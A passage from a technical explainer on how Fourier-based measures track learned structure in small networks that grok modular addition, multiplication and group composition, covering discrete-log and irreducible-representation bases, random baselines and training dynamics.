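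The network they trained was close to this ideal. Every frequency appeared among its 512 neurons, and the waves were similar in strength across neurons. The frequencies can't all have had the same number of neurons, since 512 isn't a multiple of 11, but the pooled spectrum would still be nearly flat.

A high pooled concentration can even accompany worse performance. He et al. compared versions of the solution with 128 neurons and weights of a fixed size, varying only how many frequencies the neurons used. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and about 0.00000003 with eight, and it was lowest with all 11. As the number of frequencies rises from one to 11, the pooled IPR falls from 1 to 0.091, while the IPR of each neuron stays at 1.

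Pooling is usually the right choice for the embedding of a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, because no single column has a special meaning. Mixing the columns by a rotation, which the next layers can undo, leaves the pooled power at each frequency unchanged but can alter the spectrum of every column. If a network uses five frequencies equally and mixes them at random, the average IPR of a column is about 0.33, while the pooled IPR is exactly 0.2. Each hidden neuron, by contrast, passes through the activation function separately, so mixing neurons would change the output. The spectrum of an individual neuron is therefore meaningful.

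Averaging over neurons still loses information. Doshi and colleagues computed an IPR for each neuron by averaging the IPRs of its three sets of weights, one for each input number and one for the output. They examined the distribution of these values over neurons as well as the mean. In one experiment, they gave random labels to 35% of the training pairs. Without regularisation, the network fitted these labels and also answered the test pairs correctly, and its neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low. They concluded that the high-IPR neurons encoded the rule and the others the memorised labels, which their pruning experiments support. The mean IPR alone could not distinguish this network from one in which every neuron had an intermediate IPR.

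The mean also gives every neuron equal weight. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor. The distribution of IPRs hardly changed, and many neurons with low IPR remained. But the learned factors were small for those neurons and large for the periodic ones, so the memorising neurons had little influence on the answer. The mean IPR doesn't reflect this, because rescaling a neuron's output doesn't change its IPR. Weighting each neuron by the size of its contribution to the output would be a simple improvement.

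### How concentrated random numbers look

Random weights don't produce a perfectly flat spectrum. In a single column of random numbers, some frequencies are stronger than others by luck, and the top-5 share selects the lucky ones. For independent numbers from a normal distribution, its expected value is

(k/n) · [1 + 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + … + 1/n]

With k = 5 and n = 48, this comes to 33%, about three times the 10.4% of a flat spectrum. For p = 23, which has only 11 frequencies, the same formula gives 79%. A score that is high for an embedding at p = 97 may therefore be ordinary for a single neuron at p = 23.

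Pooling averages out most of the chance variation. With 128 independent random columns, the power at each frequency typically varies by about 9% around its mean, and the expected top-5 share falls to about 12%. The table gives the expected values of all six measures for random weights at p = 97.

| Measure | One random column | 128 random columns, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 share | 0.33 | 0.12 |
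| IPR | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| FFD (η = 0.5) | about 0.2 | 1.00 |
| FCR | 0.44 | 0.93 |

The Gini coefficient of a single random column is already half of its maximum. The FFD depends even more on pooling. Even with no periodic structure in the data, it would fall from 1.00 for the pooled spectrum to about 0.2 for a single column.

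The figures for 128 columns assume the columns are independent. This is reasonable at the start of training but may not hold later, because weight decay can shrink an embedding until only a few independent directions matter. If a memorising network had ten such directions left, each with a random pattern and equal power, its expected top-5 share would be about 17%. A rise from 12% to 17% during the plateau could then come from the loss of directions, without any movement towards waves.

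A better baseline is the same checkpoint with the rows of its embedding matrix shuffled. Shuffling assigns each embedding to a random residue, which destroys any wave but preserves the number of directions and their strengths. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of values to expect by chance at that point in training. Zhang, Shen and colleagues made a similar check on the algorithmic complexity of the weights. Complexity had fallen as the network generalised, and shuffling the weights of a late checkpoint returned it almost to its initial level. They took this as evidence that the measure depended on how the weights were arranged and not only on their sizes. Untrained copies of the same network give a second baseline for a Fourier measure.

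### What power leaves out

All the measures built on power shares discard phase, and a network with the right frequencies but the wrong phases can fail completely. He et al. tested this with 128 neurons at p = 23, using all 11 frequencies and changing only the range of the phases. The loss was practically zero when the phases were spread over the full circle, but 4.82 when they were confined to the first fifth of it, which is worse than the 3.14 expected from guessing at random among 23 answers. The power spectrum was the same in both cases, both for individual neurons and for the whole layer.

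The phases also have to agree between layers, as they do in Gromov's hand-written weights. If the output phases in those weights were random, every neuron would still have an IPR of 1, but the waves that should peak at the right answer would largely cancel. Gromov and colleagues therefore tracked phase agreement separately. For each neuron's dominant frequency, they took the absolute value of the sine of the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase, then averaged over neurons. The result is 0 when the layers agree and about 0.64 when the phases are random. It would also be 0 if every output phase were wrong by exactly half a turn, which would turn each neuron's peak at the right answer into a trough, so the cosine of the same difference would be safer.

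A single number also doesn't show which frequencies are strong. The embedding and the output weights could each have a top-5 share of 0.90 without sharing any of their top five frequencies. The output weights would then make little use of the embedding's strongest frequencies. Comparing the two layers frequency by frequency, for instance by summing the smaller of their two shares at each one, would reveal the mismatch.

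Even the full embedding spectrum doesn't show how the network combines its inputs. Networks can use the same waves for addition and subtraction, and Furuta and colleagues found similar sparse embeddings in networks trained on each. When they froze the embedding from a network trained on one operation and used it to train a new network on the other, the new network learned faster in both directions. But when they instead froze the layers after the embedding and trained a new embedding, networks with layers from addition could not learn subtraction, or vice versa.

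## Choosing the basis when the task is not addition

The spectra so far take the residues in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on. This order suits addition, because adding 1 always moves one place along the list. For another task, such as multiplication, it can hide a regular pattern completely.

### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Relabelling the nonzero residues turns multiplication modulo a prime into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every nonzero residue has an exponent from 0 to 5, called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two residues adds their exponents, which wrap round at 6 because 3⁶ is 1 again. For example, the residues 2 and 4 have exponents equal to themselves, and these add up to 6, which wraps round to 0. The product is therefore 3⁰ = 1, which matches 2 × 4 = 8 ≡ 1 (mod 7).

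Every nonzero residue modulo 7 is a power of 3, so multiplying these residues is the same task as adding their exponents modulo 6. A network can do it by rotation if its embedding places the residues around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which are the successive powers of 3. A number whose powers reach every nonzero residue is called a primitive root. Every prime has at least one, and switching to another only relabels the frequencies.

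Suppose an embedding has two columns, the cosine and the sine of frequency 2 in this order:

| Residue | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cosine column | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sine column | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

In exponent order, frequency 2 has all the power. If we give residue 0 a row of zeros and list the residues from 0 to 6 instead, the power shares are:

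| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine column | 53.5% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Sine column | 13.2% | 66.4% | 20.4% |
| Both columns pooled | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The pooled spectrum is exactly flat. The same happens at every prime when an embedding contains the cosine and sine of a frequency with equal strength, so a perfect solution can look less structured in the ordinary basis than random weights do.

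The code for the discrete-log spectrum needs two changes from the version for addition:

```
order = [pow(g, m, p) for m in range(p - 1)]  # g is a primitive root
F = np.fft.rfft(W_E[order], axis=0)[1:]       # residue 0 left out
power = (np.abs(F) ** 2).sum(axis=1)
power[:-1] *= 2                               # these stand for pairs
share = power / power.sum()
```

The doubling is necessary because the list now has an even length, p − 1. Its highest frequency, which alternates between 1 and −1, has no partner, while each of the other entries represents a pair.

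*The Discrete-Log Clock* compared ordinary and discrete-log order on the embedding of one transformer, trained on 30% of the products of nonzero residues modulo 113. Out of a possible 56, the effective number of frequencies was 52.7 in ordinary order and 4.1 in discrete-log order. 496 of the 512 hidden neurons had more than 85% of their power at a single frequency in discrete-log order, and none did in ordinary order. Networks at ten primes from 59 to 113 all had sparse discrete-log spectra, with four to seven key frequencies. However, only about 80% of the networks with other random seeds at p = 113 showed the same mechanism, so discrete-log order is a good first choice but is not guaranteed to work.

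*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) had already used discrete-log order to write down exact weights for multiplication. The weights follow Gromov's recipe for addition, with each nonzero residue replaced by its exponent and a separate neuron for 0, which has no exponent. In a network trained at p = 97, the neurons' average inverse participation ratio (IPR), computed in the same order, rose steadily during training.

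### Why different measures seem to suit different operations

Furuta and colleagues used the ordinary order for every task, and concluded that different operations need different measures. With three seeds per task, they followed the FFD and FCR of the embedding:

| Task | FFD | FCR |
|---|---|---|
| a + b and a − b | Falls | Stays high |
| ab | Stays at 1.0 | Falls |
| ab + b | Falls | Falls |
| aⁿ + bⁿ | As for ab, but falls more when n is odd | Falls, especially when n is even |
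| (a + b)ⁿ | Falls | Stays high when n is odd, falls when n is even |

Under multiplication, the FFD stays at 1.0 because a wave in exponent order spreads its power evenly over the ordinary frequencies. The FCR falls because the ordinary transform builds each of these waves from cosines alone or sines alone. The residue −1 lies halfway round the circle of exponents (modulo 7 it is 6, with exponent 3), so a wave of even frequency has the same value at n and −n and consists only of cosines, while a wave of odd frequency has opposite values there and consists only of sines.

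The FCR can then fall only if the even or the odd frequencies have most of the power. A network that used even and odd frequencies equally could solve multiplication perfectly while its FFD and FCR stayed high. In the network from *The Discrete-Log Clock*, three of the four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) were even, which would produce a bias towards cosines like the one Furuta and colleagues observed. The row for residue 0 may add to the bias, since it contributes only to the cosine parts.

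Furuta and colleagues interpret the fall in both measures on ab + b as a combination of the patterns for addition and multiplication. But ab + b equals (a + 1)b, which is multiplication with one input shifted by 1. The shift alone could lower both measures, because it changes the phase of each ordinary frequency by a different amount. In an idealised embedding with one even frequency, half of it shifted, the FFD would be about 0.83 and the FCR about 0.56.

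In their experiments with frozen layers, an embedding from a network trained on addition did not help a new network learn multiplication, nor did one from multiplication help with addition. The layers after the embedding did transfer in both directions when the new network trained its own embedding and output matrix. We would expect this if both networks add by rotation and differ mainly in how they place the residues on the circle.

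### Irreducible representations

Some operations cannot be turned into addition by any relabelling. The standard example is composing permutations, where the result can depend on the order, as it never does when adding numbers. With three cards in a row, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

Permutations do form a group, a set with an operation that is associative, has an identity element (which changes nothing) and lets every element be undone by another. Residues under addition form a group, and so do the nonzero residues of a prime under multiplication. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying matrices reproduces the operation:

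ρ(a) · ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

For addition, the matrix for residue a at one frequency is the 2 × 2 rotation by the angle ωa, and its entries are the cosine and sine in the embedding. A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits its matrices into smaller independent blocks. The irreducible representations of a group correspond to the single frequencies used for addition. Groups in which order matters need some matrices larger than 1 × 1, because ordinary numbers have the same product in either order.

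*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn any finite group this way. The embedding supplies ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer multiplies them, and the output layer scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The sum reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity. For modular addition the score is 2 cos ω(a + b − c), so the rotation method is a special case.

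Their main test was S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. It has seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The equivalent of the power at one frequency is

P(ρ) = (d/|G|) · ‖Σ₉ f(g) ρ(g)‖²

where f is one column of the embedding, the sum runs over all elements g, d is the dimension of ρ, |G| is the number of elements, and ‖·‖² adds the squared sizes of the matrix entries. These powers add up to the total of f(g)², as Parseval's identity requires.

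Two representations accounted for almost all of the variation in the embedding. The four-dimensional "standard" representation accounted for 93.0%, and the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which is 1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, accounted for 7.0%. A representation of dimension d covers d² independent patterns, so random columns would give the standard representation 13.4% and the sign representation 0.8%. The sign representation exceeded its random level by the larger factor, despite its small share.

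Chughtai and colleagues then trained two architectures on seven groups. They identified the important representations from each network's outputs, so those representations might not have explained the embedding. In every group, however, they explained at least 94% of the embedding's variation on average. The set of important representations varied with the random seed, as the key frequencies do in addition.

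*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this pattern. It proves that training drives each neuron of a two-layer squaring network towards a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate, for any finite group. The proof assumes training on the complete table and uses an approximation for small outputs, so it explains the final form better than the delay before generalisation.

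It is less clear how networks compute with these representations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposes a different algorithm for permutations, based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. The paper also analyses its networks with the group Fourier transform, but a concentrated spectrum is compatible with either algorithm.

### One set of activations in three orders

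The comparisons so far use networks that have finished training. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested how much the basis affects when structure becomes visible during training. The paper revises an earlier version and withdraws that version's causal and predictive claims. Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 20 seeds per prime, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

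The measure, FSD_gen, uses the hidden neurons of the first layer rather than the embedding. For each neuron, it averages the activation over all input pairs with the same answer, which gives a profile with one number per answer. The Fourier transform of the profile shows which frequency, or in general which irreducible representation, is strongest in that neuron. If s is the share of neurons that agree on the most popular one, and m is the number of candidates, then

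FSD_gen = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

The score is 1 when all neurons have the same candidate and 0 when they are split evenly among the candidates. At p = 97 there are 48 candidates, so the study's threshold of 0.50 requires about 51% of the neurons to have the same one.

Agreement is a narrower property than concentration. A network with its neurons divided equally among four frequencies would score only 0.23, although its spectrum would be sparse. Averaging by answer can also cancel a neuron's activity completely, so a low score doesn't prove that the network lacks structure. Unlike a spectrum of the embedding, the measure requires the held-out pairs, because the profiles use every input pair.

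Sivasankar then computed the score for each profile with the answers in discrete-log order, in natural order and in 20 random orders, averaging the random results. The network, the activations and the threshold were identical, so only the basis differed. The discrete-log score reached the threshold before the other two in all 60 networks. When the score had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps, the discrete-log score was first in 59 of the 60.

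A shared threshold is not quite fair, however, because untrained networks tend to score higher in discrete-log order than in natural order. Sivasankar scored 200 untrained networks for each task and order. At p = 97, 95% of them scored below 0.24 in discrete-log order and below 0.05 in natural order. From those levels, the score had to rise by 0.26 in discrete-log order to reach the threshold of 0.50, but by 0.45 in natural order. Using random noise in place of the profiles would have hidden this difference, because 95% of noise scores at p = 97 are below 0.02. Sivasankar suggests that averaging by answer creates some group structure even in random networks, but did not test this.

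To correct for the head start, Sivasankar set the threshold for each order at that order's 95% level in untrained networks plus a fixed rise, and tried five rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The discrete-log score still crossed its threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime, against either alternative and with or without the 500-step rule.

The smaller rises are a fairer test because the wrong orders have less room to reach a high threshold. If every neuron used the same frequency, the score would be 1 in discrete-log order but typically only 0.35 to 0.40 in the wrong orders, so requiring a rise of 0.35 would put the wrong orders' thresholds close to the highest score they can normally reach. With a rise of 0.10 and no 500-step rule, the discrete-log score beat the natural order by 16 networks to 4 at p = 59, 19 to 0 at p = 97 and 16 to 2 at p = 113, with the remaining networks tied.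 The advantage is therefore real, though the original threshold exaggerated its size. The comparison shows which basis reveals the structure first, but is little help in predicting when a particular network will generalise.

### The same test on six groups

Sivasankar repeated the test on six finite groups, again with 20 seeds each. D₁₆ is the group of rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon. The elements of a product such as Z₅ × Z₅ are pairs of residues, added component by component. The table compares the score in irreducible representations with the score in random orders. The third column gives the score that a layer in perfect agreement would get in a random order. The last column counts how many of the ten equal-rise tests (five rises, each with and without the 500-step rule) showed the irreducible representations coming first significantly more often.

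| Group | Networks in which irreducible representations came first–second (threshold 0.50, held 500 steps) | Perfect layer in random order | Equal-rise tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₅ | 20–0 | 0.03–0.06 | 10 of 10 |
| D₁₆ | 18–1 | 0.21–0.27 | 0 of 10 |
| Z₄ × Z₅ | 19–0 | 0.42–0.49 | 10 of 10 |
| Z₅ × Z₅ | 19–1 | 0.42–0.52 | 7 of 10 |
| Z₈ × Z₉ | 20–0 | 0.38–0.45 | 10 of 10 |
| Z₈ × Z₈ | 19–1 | 0.38–0.46 | 10 of 10 |

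D₁₆ looks like a success with the common threshold, but its advantage disappears when each score has to rise by the same amount. This is partly because FSD_gen excludes one-dimensional representations in groups where order matters. When the D₁₆ networks crossed the threshold, those representations held an average of 49% of the power in the profiles, compared with 15% in untrained networks. Neurons that share such a representation also have the same profile up to scale, so they agree in any order. Including the one-dimensional representations moved the comparison in the expected direction, but not significantly, so the failure is only partly explained.

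The order in which a dataset lists its elements can also be a poor control. For the four product groups, this order was close to a natural one, and many perfect layers would score 1.00 in it. Irreducible representations had no significant advantage over it in any of the four groups. The dataset's order hid most of the structure only in S₅.

Sivasankar's earlier drafts mistakenly ranked complex conjugates separately, although they have equal power, like the entries at k and p − k in an ordinary transform. Rounding errors of about one part in 10¹⁴ therefore determined which of the two ranked higher for each neuron. As a result, a layer with every neuron at the same frequency scored 0.52 on Z₈ × Z₉, barely above the threshold, instead of 1.00. Merging each pair fixed this, and 17 of the 20 Z₈ × Z₉ networks then crossed the threshold before generalising, up from 6.

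### Choosing a basis in practice

If the task's group is known, we should choose the basis from the group before looking at the checkpoints. For multiplication modulo a prime, we leave out 0 and order the remaining residues by discrete logarithm. For a non-commutative group, we use all the irreducible representations and compare their powers after dividing each by d², where d is the representation's dimension. As a control, we compute the same measure in several random orders, each with its own untrained level. Separate untrained levels matter more for activations averaged by answer than for an embedding with independent random starting weights, which look equally random in every order.

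A network trained on several operations may need more than one basis. Dalal and colleagues found that networks trained on both addition and multiplication mix the two spectra in the same embedding dimensions. A Fourier transform over the numbers in their ordinary order would then show the multiplication part as a flat background beneath the addition peaks.

Some tasks contain groups without being groups themselves. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so no operation can undo multiplication by 3. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) sorted the residues into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. If the modulus has no repeated prime factor, each class is a group under multiplication and has its own Fourier transform. In a transformer trained at modulus 165, a few frequencies explained over 94% of the embedding's variation in each of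 the five largest classes. The classes with 8 or 10 residues have only five Fourier components each once conjugates are merged, so this result is weaker evidence for them than for the class of 80.

For other formulas, it helps to look for addition inside them. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* conjectures that standard networks generalise fully on tasks of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where g₁, g₂ and h are any functions on the residues. For a² + b², this form suggests that the embedding should be periodic in the square of the residue, while the output should be periodic in the residue itself. This fits the results of Furuta and colleagues, who found a sparse output map but a dense, cosine-heavy embedding on this task.

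In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) studied the main directions in which training changed the attention weights, and measured which input pairs responded most to a small step along them. For addition and multiplication, the response followed a single wave in the matching basis. For a² + b², no simple one-dimensional basis was enough to describe the response, and combinations of addition and multiplication features explained only part of it.

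When the group is unknown but the full answer table is available, a program can test whether the table satisfies the group rules and, if so, whether the powers of a single element reach all the others. If they do, listing the elements as successive powers puts them in the right order. *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) shows how to recover the table from the weights, by combining the weights for g and h and finding the element whose weights match best. But this method requires a network whose symmetries have already forced its weights into the form of the group's Fourier transform, so it may not work on an ordinary transformer during the plateau.

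Searching for the order that makes the spectrum sparsest is risky, because there are so many possible orders that one can usually make random numbers look smooth, for instance by sorting the residues by their values in one column. An order found this way needs testing on other networks that learn the same operation from different random starting weights.

Another option is a measure that doesn't depend on the order. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) computed a matrix describing how strongly the outputs respond to each combination of inputs. They compared the matrix at each stage of training with the one from the finished model. The similarity rose gradually while test accuracy was still near zero, and the measure needed no reordering for multiplication. It requires the finished model, so it can show progress during the plateau afterwards but can't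 predict generalisation during the run.

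## How the spectrum changes during a grokking run

Nanda and colleagues tracked their p = 113 transformer throughout training using two measures based on its five key frequencies. Both start from the Fourier transform of the output scores over all pairs of inputs. For the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the 20 components at the key frequencies, then computed the network's loss from these. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs.

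The two deletions separate the rule from the memorised answers. If a network uses a lookup table, with its power spread over all frequencies, removing five of them should hardly affect its answers, so the excluded loss stays close to the training loss. If it uses rotation, the excluded loss is high. The restricted loss measures how well the rotation would work without the memorised part.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

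Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases. A circuit here means the set of weights that carry out the rotation.

| | Memorisation (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Flat |
| Held-out loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |

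At step 1,400, the network did not use the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps, the training loss and the held-out loss stayed flat but the excluded loss climbed, because the network was relying more and more on the key frequencies to give the same answers to the training pairs. Accuracy computed from the key frequencies alone also rose before held-out accuracy did, so the network had learned the rule but the memorised part still outweighed it. Held-out accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, when the sum of squared weights, which had been falling smoothly, dropped sharply.

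Four more runs went through the same phases. All five had finished memorising by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each.

Neither loss can be computed during a run, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. For the excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues mention an alternative that computes it for each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This still requires running the network on every pair, but it needs the correct answers only for the training pairs.

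They also tracked the Gini coefficients of the embedding matrix and the neuron-to-logit map. Both were fairly flat during memorisation and rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, together with held-out accuracy. This makes the embedding look like a poor early sign of generalisation, but the late rise may be partly due to the formula. They computed the coefficient from amplitudes instead of power, which gives weak frequencies more influence. The table compares the two versions for the earlier five-peak spectrum at p = 97, with three levels of noise between the peaks.

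| Power outside the five peaks | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of power | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gini coefficient of amplitudes | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Inverse participation ratio (IPR) | 0.056 | 0.162 | 0.196 |

Most of the rise in the IPR and the Gini coefficient of power happens while the noise falls from 50% to 10%. When the noise reaches 10%, the Gini coefficient of amplitudes has risen only halfway. A curve of power shares from the same run might therefore have risen earlier.

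### Competition inside each neuron

He and colleagues found that concentration rose much sooner, while the network was still memorising. For this run they trained their p = 23 network on 75% of the pairs, with a weight decay of 2.0, and tracked the average IPR of the neurons' weights.

In this run, the network adds its two inputs together before applying the activation function, so it always gives (3, 8) and (8, 3) the same answer. With a random 75% split, about 72% of held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, which explains why held-out accuracy reached about 70% during memorisation. The network failed completely on the remaining held-out pairs, and accuracy on those pairs is the better measure of generalisation here.

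He and colleagues explain the early concentration as a competition between frequencies within each neuron. Their equations assume a squaring activation, small weights and the complete addition table. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its amplitude in the input weights, β its amplitude in the output weights, and D the phase mismatch between the two layers (twice the input phase minus the output phase). Then

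dα/dt ≈ 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

No other frequency appears in these equations, so each one grows independently. The mismatch D shrinks over time, which speeds up growth, and larger amplitudes grow faster. Small initial differences in amplitude therefore widen quickly. Suppose two frequencies both have D = 0 and α = √2 · β, and one starts 10% larger. When the larger one has grown tenfold, it is twice the size of the smaller one, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times the size.

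This competition begins in the first training steps and needs only the gradient from the training pairs, so it can raise the IPR before the rule works. Leaving pairs out of the training set disturbs the competition but doesn't stop it. Wang and colleagues calculate, for a similar network, that missing pairs add an error to the gradient that averages to zero over possible training sets.

By the end of memorisation, the phases of the two layers roughly match and the IPR has risen considerably. The losing frequencies have also grown, but more slowly. He and colleagues call the result a "perturbed Fourier solution", which fits the training pairs perfectly but fails on unseen ones. The IPR can be high at this stage even when a neuron still has substantial power at other frequencies. For example, with sine and cosine merged, a neuron at p = 23 with 70% of its power at one frequency and the other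 30% spread evenly across the rest scores about 0.50, against 0.17 for a random neuron.

In the first stage of generalisation, the leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the held-out loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates, and held-out accuracy rises slowly towards 100%.

The two teams agree on cleanup but differ about what comes before it. Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies unused during memorisation, whereas He and colleagues found some frequencies already growing stronger than others. They measured different things, since the excluded loss depends on the network's outputs and the IPR on its weights. A frequency could grow in the weights for some time before it much affects the answers. He and colleagues also trained on 75% of the pairs instead of 30%, which may have strengthened the rule earlier.

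The sum of squared weights fell while the circuit formed in Nanda and colleagues' run, but the weights kept growing well into generalisation in He and colleagues' run. A falling weight norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a circuit is forming.

### A threshold set by weight decay

According to Wang and colleagues, weight decay also affects which frequencies get started. In their equations, a frequency has one amplitude in each of three sets of weights (for a, for b and for the output). Each amplitude grows in proportion to the product of the other two and decays in proportion to its own size. In the simplest case the three amplitudes are equal and their phases match, so a single equation describes all of them:

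dx/dt = C · x² − λ · x

Here x is the amplitude, λ is the weight decay and C is a constant. The amplitude grows if it starts above λ/C and shrinks to zero if it starts below, so doubling the weight decay doubles this threshold. If the amplitude of every frequency in a neuron starts below the threshold, the whole neuron decays to zero.

Their experiments are consistent with this account. In a network with 2,000 neurons at p = 113, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero. A few grew as accuracy rose, and these had most of their power at one frequency. Wang and colleagues also compared the 100 most concentrated neurons with the 100 least concentrated. The concentrated group grew most, and the growth came mainly from the correctly labelled training pairs and hardly at all from the randomly labelled ones.

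Fading neurons can distort a trace, because the average IPR counts them as much as active neurons. In a network like this one, the average could stay low even after the active neurons' weights have become nearly pure waves.

The threshold applies to small weights early in training and doesn't explain everything weight decay does. Without decay, the threshold is zero and every frequency can grow, yet the network failed on every held-out pair, probably because nothing removed the memorised part.

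### Energy outside the final frequencies

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the Fourier energy of a network's output function, not its embedding, lies outside the frequencies it ends up with. They trained five one-layer transformers on half of the pairs at p = 97. After each network had generalised, they picked out the frequencies that held 99% of its energy, which numbered between 11 and 21 depending on the run. They then calculated the share of energy outside this set at checkpoints 500 steps apart.

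Before generalisation, between 9.5% and 15.9% of the energy lay outside the final set of frequencies, compared with the 78% to 92% expected from an even spread. A network that still fails on most held-out pairs can thus have well over 80% of its energy at those frequencies. At generalisation, the share outside was below 0.4% in all five runs. This share also tracked the validation loss; across checkpoints before generalisation, it explained 77% of the variation in how far the loss was above its final level.

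The final figure is low partly because the set was chosen to hold 99% of the final energy, which leaves only about 1% outside it. Truong and colleagues also report identical values, to five decimal places, at generalisation and 5,000 steps later. Both values may come from the same checkpoint, in which case they don't show how low the share outside the set was at generalisation.

The early figure is more informative, but its timing is vague. These networks had memorised their training pairs by step 800 and generalised between steps 1,600 and 2,000, so measurements every 500 steps would fall on the plateau only about twice. Truong and colleagues attribute the early concentration to a natural tendency of transformers to learn low-frequency waves. This explanation fits the task poorly, because renaming the residues turns low frequencies into high ones. A circuit that was already well developed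 by step 1,000 or 1,500 seems a better explanation. The constant term may also contribute, since their formula doesn't exclude it.

### Why accuracy lags behind the embedding

Accuracy depends only on which candidate answer scores highest, so it can stay near chance while the scores improve steadily. Suppose that on a held-out pair at p = 113, the rule gives the right answer a fixed lead over each of the 112 wrong ones, and the memorised part adds independent random noise to every score. The largest noise term among the wrong answers will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule's lead has to overcome it.

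| Lead of the right answer, in standard deviations of the noise | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate accuracy | 1% | 8% | 48% | 91% | 99% |

If the lead stays constant, cutting the noise to a quarter can raise accuracy from 8% to 91%. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay alone shrinks a weight to a quarter of its size in about 1,400 steps if the gradient does nothing to restore it. A smooth decline in the memorised part can therefore raise accuracy suddenly without a sudden change in the embedding.

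The weights shrink at roughly the pace set by weight decay. In ten runs at p = 97, Truong and colleagues found that the squared weight norm fell from about 3,700 at memorisation to about 300, closely following an exponential curve with a rate of 0.14% per step. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 0.1% per step, and so their squared norm by about 0.2%. The measured rate is slower, which suggests that the gradient was rebuilding part of what decay removed. Truong and colleagues instead conclude that the optimiser speeds up the decay, because they compare the 0.14% with the 0.1% rate for the weights themselves.

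The last layer can also limit accuracy. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divided each network into an encoder, which starts with the embedding and turns the inputs into hidden activations, and a readout, the final layer, which turns those activations into scores. They studied modular addition at p = 113, composition of permutations and sparse parity, with three random seeds for each task.

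The critical dimension measures how well the encoder separates inputs with different correct answers. It is the smallest number of random directions onto which the encoder's activations can be projected with linear boundaries still separating the answer groups at least half of the time, so a lower value means better separation. The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. On the training inputs, 20% to 80% of the total fall came before held-out accuracy began to rise. On the held-out inputs, only 5% to 50% came before then, so at least half of the improvement there came during or after the rise in accuracy.

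The readout's gradient updates matched the correct answers better for training inputs than for held-out inputs. This gap was typically largest on the plateau and faded as the networks generalised. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. The proposed explanation is that the readout settles on whatever fits the training pairs before the encoder is good enough to support a general rule.

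This helps explain how an embedding could show clear waves on the plateau while the network still gets held-out pairs wrong. The later encoder layers have to combine the waves, and the readout has to stop relying on features that work only for the training pairs. Chou and colleagues' measures don't use the Fourier transform, so they don't show how far ahead the embedding is. One way to locate the delay is to freeze the encoder at a plateau checkpoint and fit a new, regularised readout on the training pairs. If it does much better on held-out pairs than the network's own readout, the network's readout is limiting accuracy.

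### Concentration in the finished embedding

Concentration settles at different levels in different networks. Manir and Rupa reported top-five shares at p = 97 from one random seed per network. Their two networks without attention were multilayer perceptrons.

| Network | Share of the five largest components | Delay between memorising and generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 98.5% (including the constant term) | 12,000 steps |
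| Perceptron with ReLU | 75.6% | 80,000 steps |
| Perceptron with GELU | 74.7% | 26,000 steps |

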